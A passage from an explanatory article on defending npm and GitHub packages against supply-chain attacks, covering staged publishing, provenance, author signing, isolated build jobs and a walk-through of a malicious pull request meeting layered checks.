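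No one has published figures on how many attacks staged publishing has stopped. It became available only in May 2026 and projects have to opt in, so there may be little to count yet. Each release takes a few minutes of a maintainer's time and has to wait if that person is asleep or on holiday. Approval proves only that a maintainer was present. Someone who approves 30 releases a week may not inspect any of them, and an insider such as Jia Tan would approve a malicious one.

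npm has added a delay for accounts as well. GitHub now makes an important npm account read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, so that the real owner has time to object.

### Provenance and the argument over signing

Provenance blocks a different step, in which an attacker builds a package on a private computer and uploads it with a stolen credential. That package would have no record connecting it to the project's source and build service. If users refuse versions without a valid record, the upload is useless to the attacker.

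Few users refuse packages without provenance, partly because many legitimate packages lack it. Refusing them may become easier. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) describes a new service that can block a download based on its provenance, age, install scripts or a malware advisory. A less burdensome rule would raise an alarm only when a new version of a package that has always had provenance lacks it.

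Several of the five attacks on AWS's list, like ChainDrop, came with valid provenance. Provenance still forces the attacker to go through the project's repository or build service, where the attack leaves a commit or a log that investigators can find.

Some developers instead want each maintainer to sign packages with a private key that neither GitHub nor npm holds. Users' computers would reject any package with a missing or unfamiliar signature. One of these developers, quoted by InfoQ, bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. The domain and a password reset were enough to send code to about 70,000 companies. A 72-hour freeze would not have helped, because the real author no longer received email at that address and might never have noticed. Requiring a signature would have helped, because buying the domain doesn't give someone the author's key.

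Supporters of signing point to Linux distributions, which have signed packages since the 1990s. One commenter argues that distributions are safer mainly because few people can release packages and releases take time. If attackers control the system that builds and signs packages, it will sign malicious ones too. Signing would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was entitled to sign releases.

These arguments are compatible, since signatures defend against account takeovers and delays defend against any attack that is discovered quickly. A registry can impose a delay on its own, but signing requires hundreds of thousands of volunteers to look after a key for years, and a safe procedure for those who lose it. According to InfoQ, npm has turned down proposals for author signing for a decade because signing might deter contributors. npm could still offer it as an option for the most popular packages,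 where a few hundred maintainers would cover a large share of downloads.

### Isolated builds and restricted permissions

The defences described so far all try to keep malicious code from running. Isolation limits what the code can do once it runs, so an attacker gains less from each install. Insanitybit reviews the ten attacks Woodruff discusses and finds that most needed both access to passwords or keys and a connection to send them out. A build rarely needs both at once.

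A project can therefore split a release into separate jobs:

1. The first job downloads the dependencies. It has a network connection but no secrets.
2. The second compiles and tests the code, including everything in the dependencies. It has neither secrets nor a connection.
3. The third uploads the result. It has a credential and a connection but runs no code from the project or its dependencies.

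Malicious code in a dependency would run in the second job, which contains nothing to steal and has no way to send data out. The code could still alter the finished package, which the third job would then publish.

Jobs that outsiders can start must also be unable to change files used by jobs that hold publishing credentials. Build services keep a cache of downloaded files to save time, and attackers have used it to pass malicious code from the first kind of job to the second. Since June 2026, GitHub has let jobs that outsiders can start read the shared cache but not write to it. GitHub is also testing a firewall for build jobs, which so far records outgoing connections without blocking them. StepSecurity noticed the tj-actions attack from this kind of record.

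The evidence for isolation comes from single cases. Restricted credentials limited what hackerbot-claw could do at Datadog, while the scanner that ran the Mythos 5 package had access to real credentials that could be stolen.

Isolation takes work to set up because many builds download something partway through and fail without a network connection. It also helps only when a program has no legitimate need for the access being blocked. A backup tool needs to read the user's files and send them somewhere, so an attacker who takes one over already has the permissions needed to steal those files.

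### One pull request through all the checks

Suppose a newcomer to an invoicing project opens a pull request that lets users save invoices as PDF files. It adds 60 lines of code and a new dependency, `pdf-lines`, whose current version is one day old. The newcomer also wrote `pdf-lines`, and its install script steals passwords. The project runs its checks in this order, starting with those that take the least work.

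1. **Tests without secrets.** The project's automated tests run on a temporary machine with no credentials and no way to change the shared cache. Opening the pull request therefore gains the attacker nothing.
2. **Rules about files.** The change touches the dependency list, so two maintainers have to approve it, whatever its risk score.
3. **Age and advisories.** The project refuses versions less than three days old, so the pull request has to wait two more days. In that time an outside scanner may report `pdf-lines`, and the registry may remove it. If the attacker published the package a month ago, this check passes at once.
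4. **Scanners.** Two scanners read `pdf-lines`, including its install script, and an alarm from either one goes to a maintainer. A language-model reviewer reads the pull request twice, with and without its description. On malware like that in the benchmark, the two scanners together would miss about one package in 40. The chance is higher if the attacker has tested the package on both.
5. **A trial installation.** npm leaves the install script off and lists it as waiting for approval. A maintainer can now ask why a package that draws PDF files needs to run anything during installation. If the answer seems plausible, the maintainer runs the script in a sandbox with decoy credentials and watches where it connects.
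6. **The maintainers' decision.** Both maintainers read the 60 lines and decide whether they want the feature and this dependency. They might ask the newcomer to use a well-known PDF package instead, which would end the attack even if nobody had suspected one.
7. **The build.** After the merge, separate jobs download, compile and upload the new release. The upload job receives a short-lived credential that can only add to the queue, and the build service signs the provenance record.
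8. **Approval of the release.** A maintainer compares the queued package with the previous release, checks that only the expected files have changed, and approves it with a security key.
9. **The users' cooldown.** Most users install the release three days or more after it appears. If the attack has got this far, early users and outside scanners have those days to find it.

The attacker in this example has to get past most of these checks with one package, and several of them take the project little effort. A pull request would face far fewer obstacles if it added no dependency and its 60 lines simply omitted the check that an invoice belongs to the person requesting it. The age rule, the package scanners and the trial installation would have nothing to examine, and the second approval would not apply unless the project also required it for code that handles access. Before the merge, only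 the language-model reviewer and one maintainer would be likely to notice the omission. If both missed it, the release would have accurate provenance and a genuine approval, and most users would install it after three days in which nobody raised an alarm.
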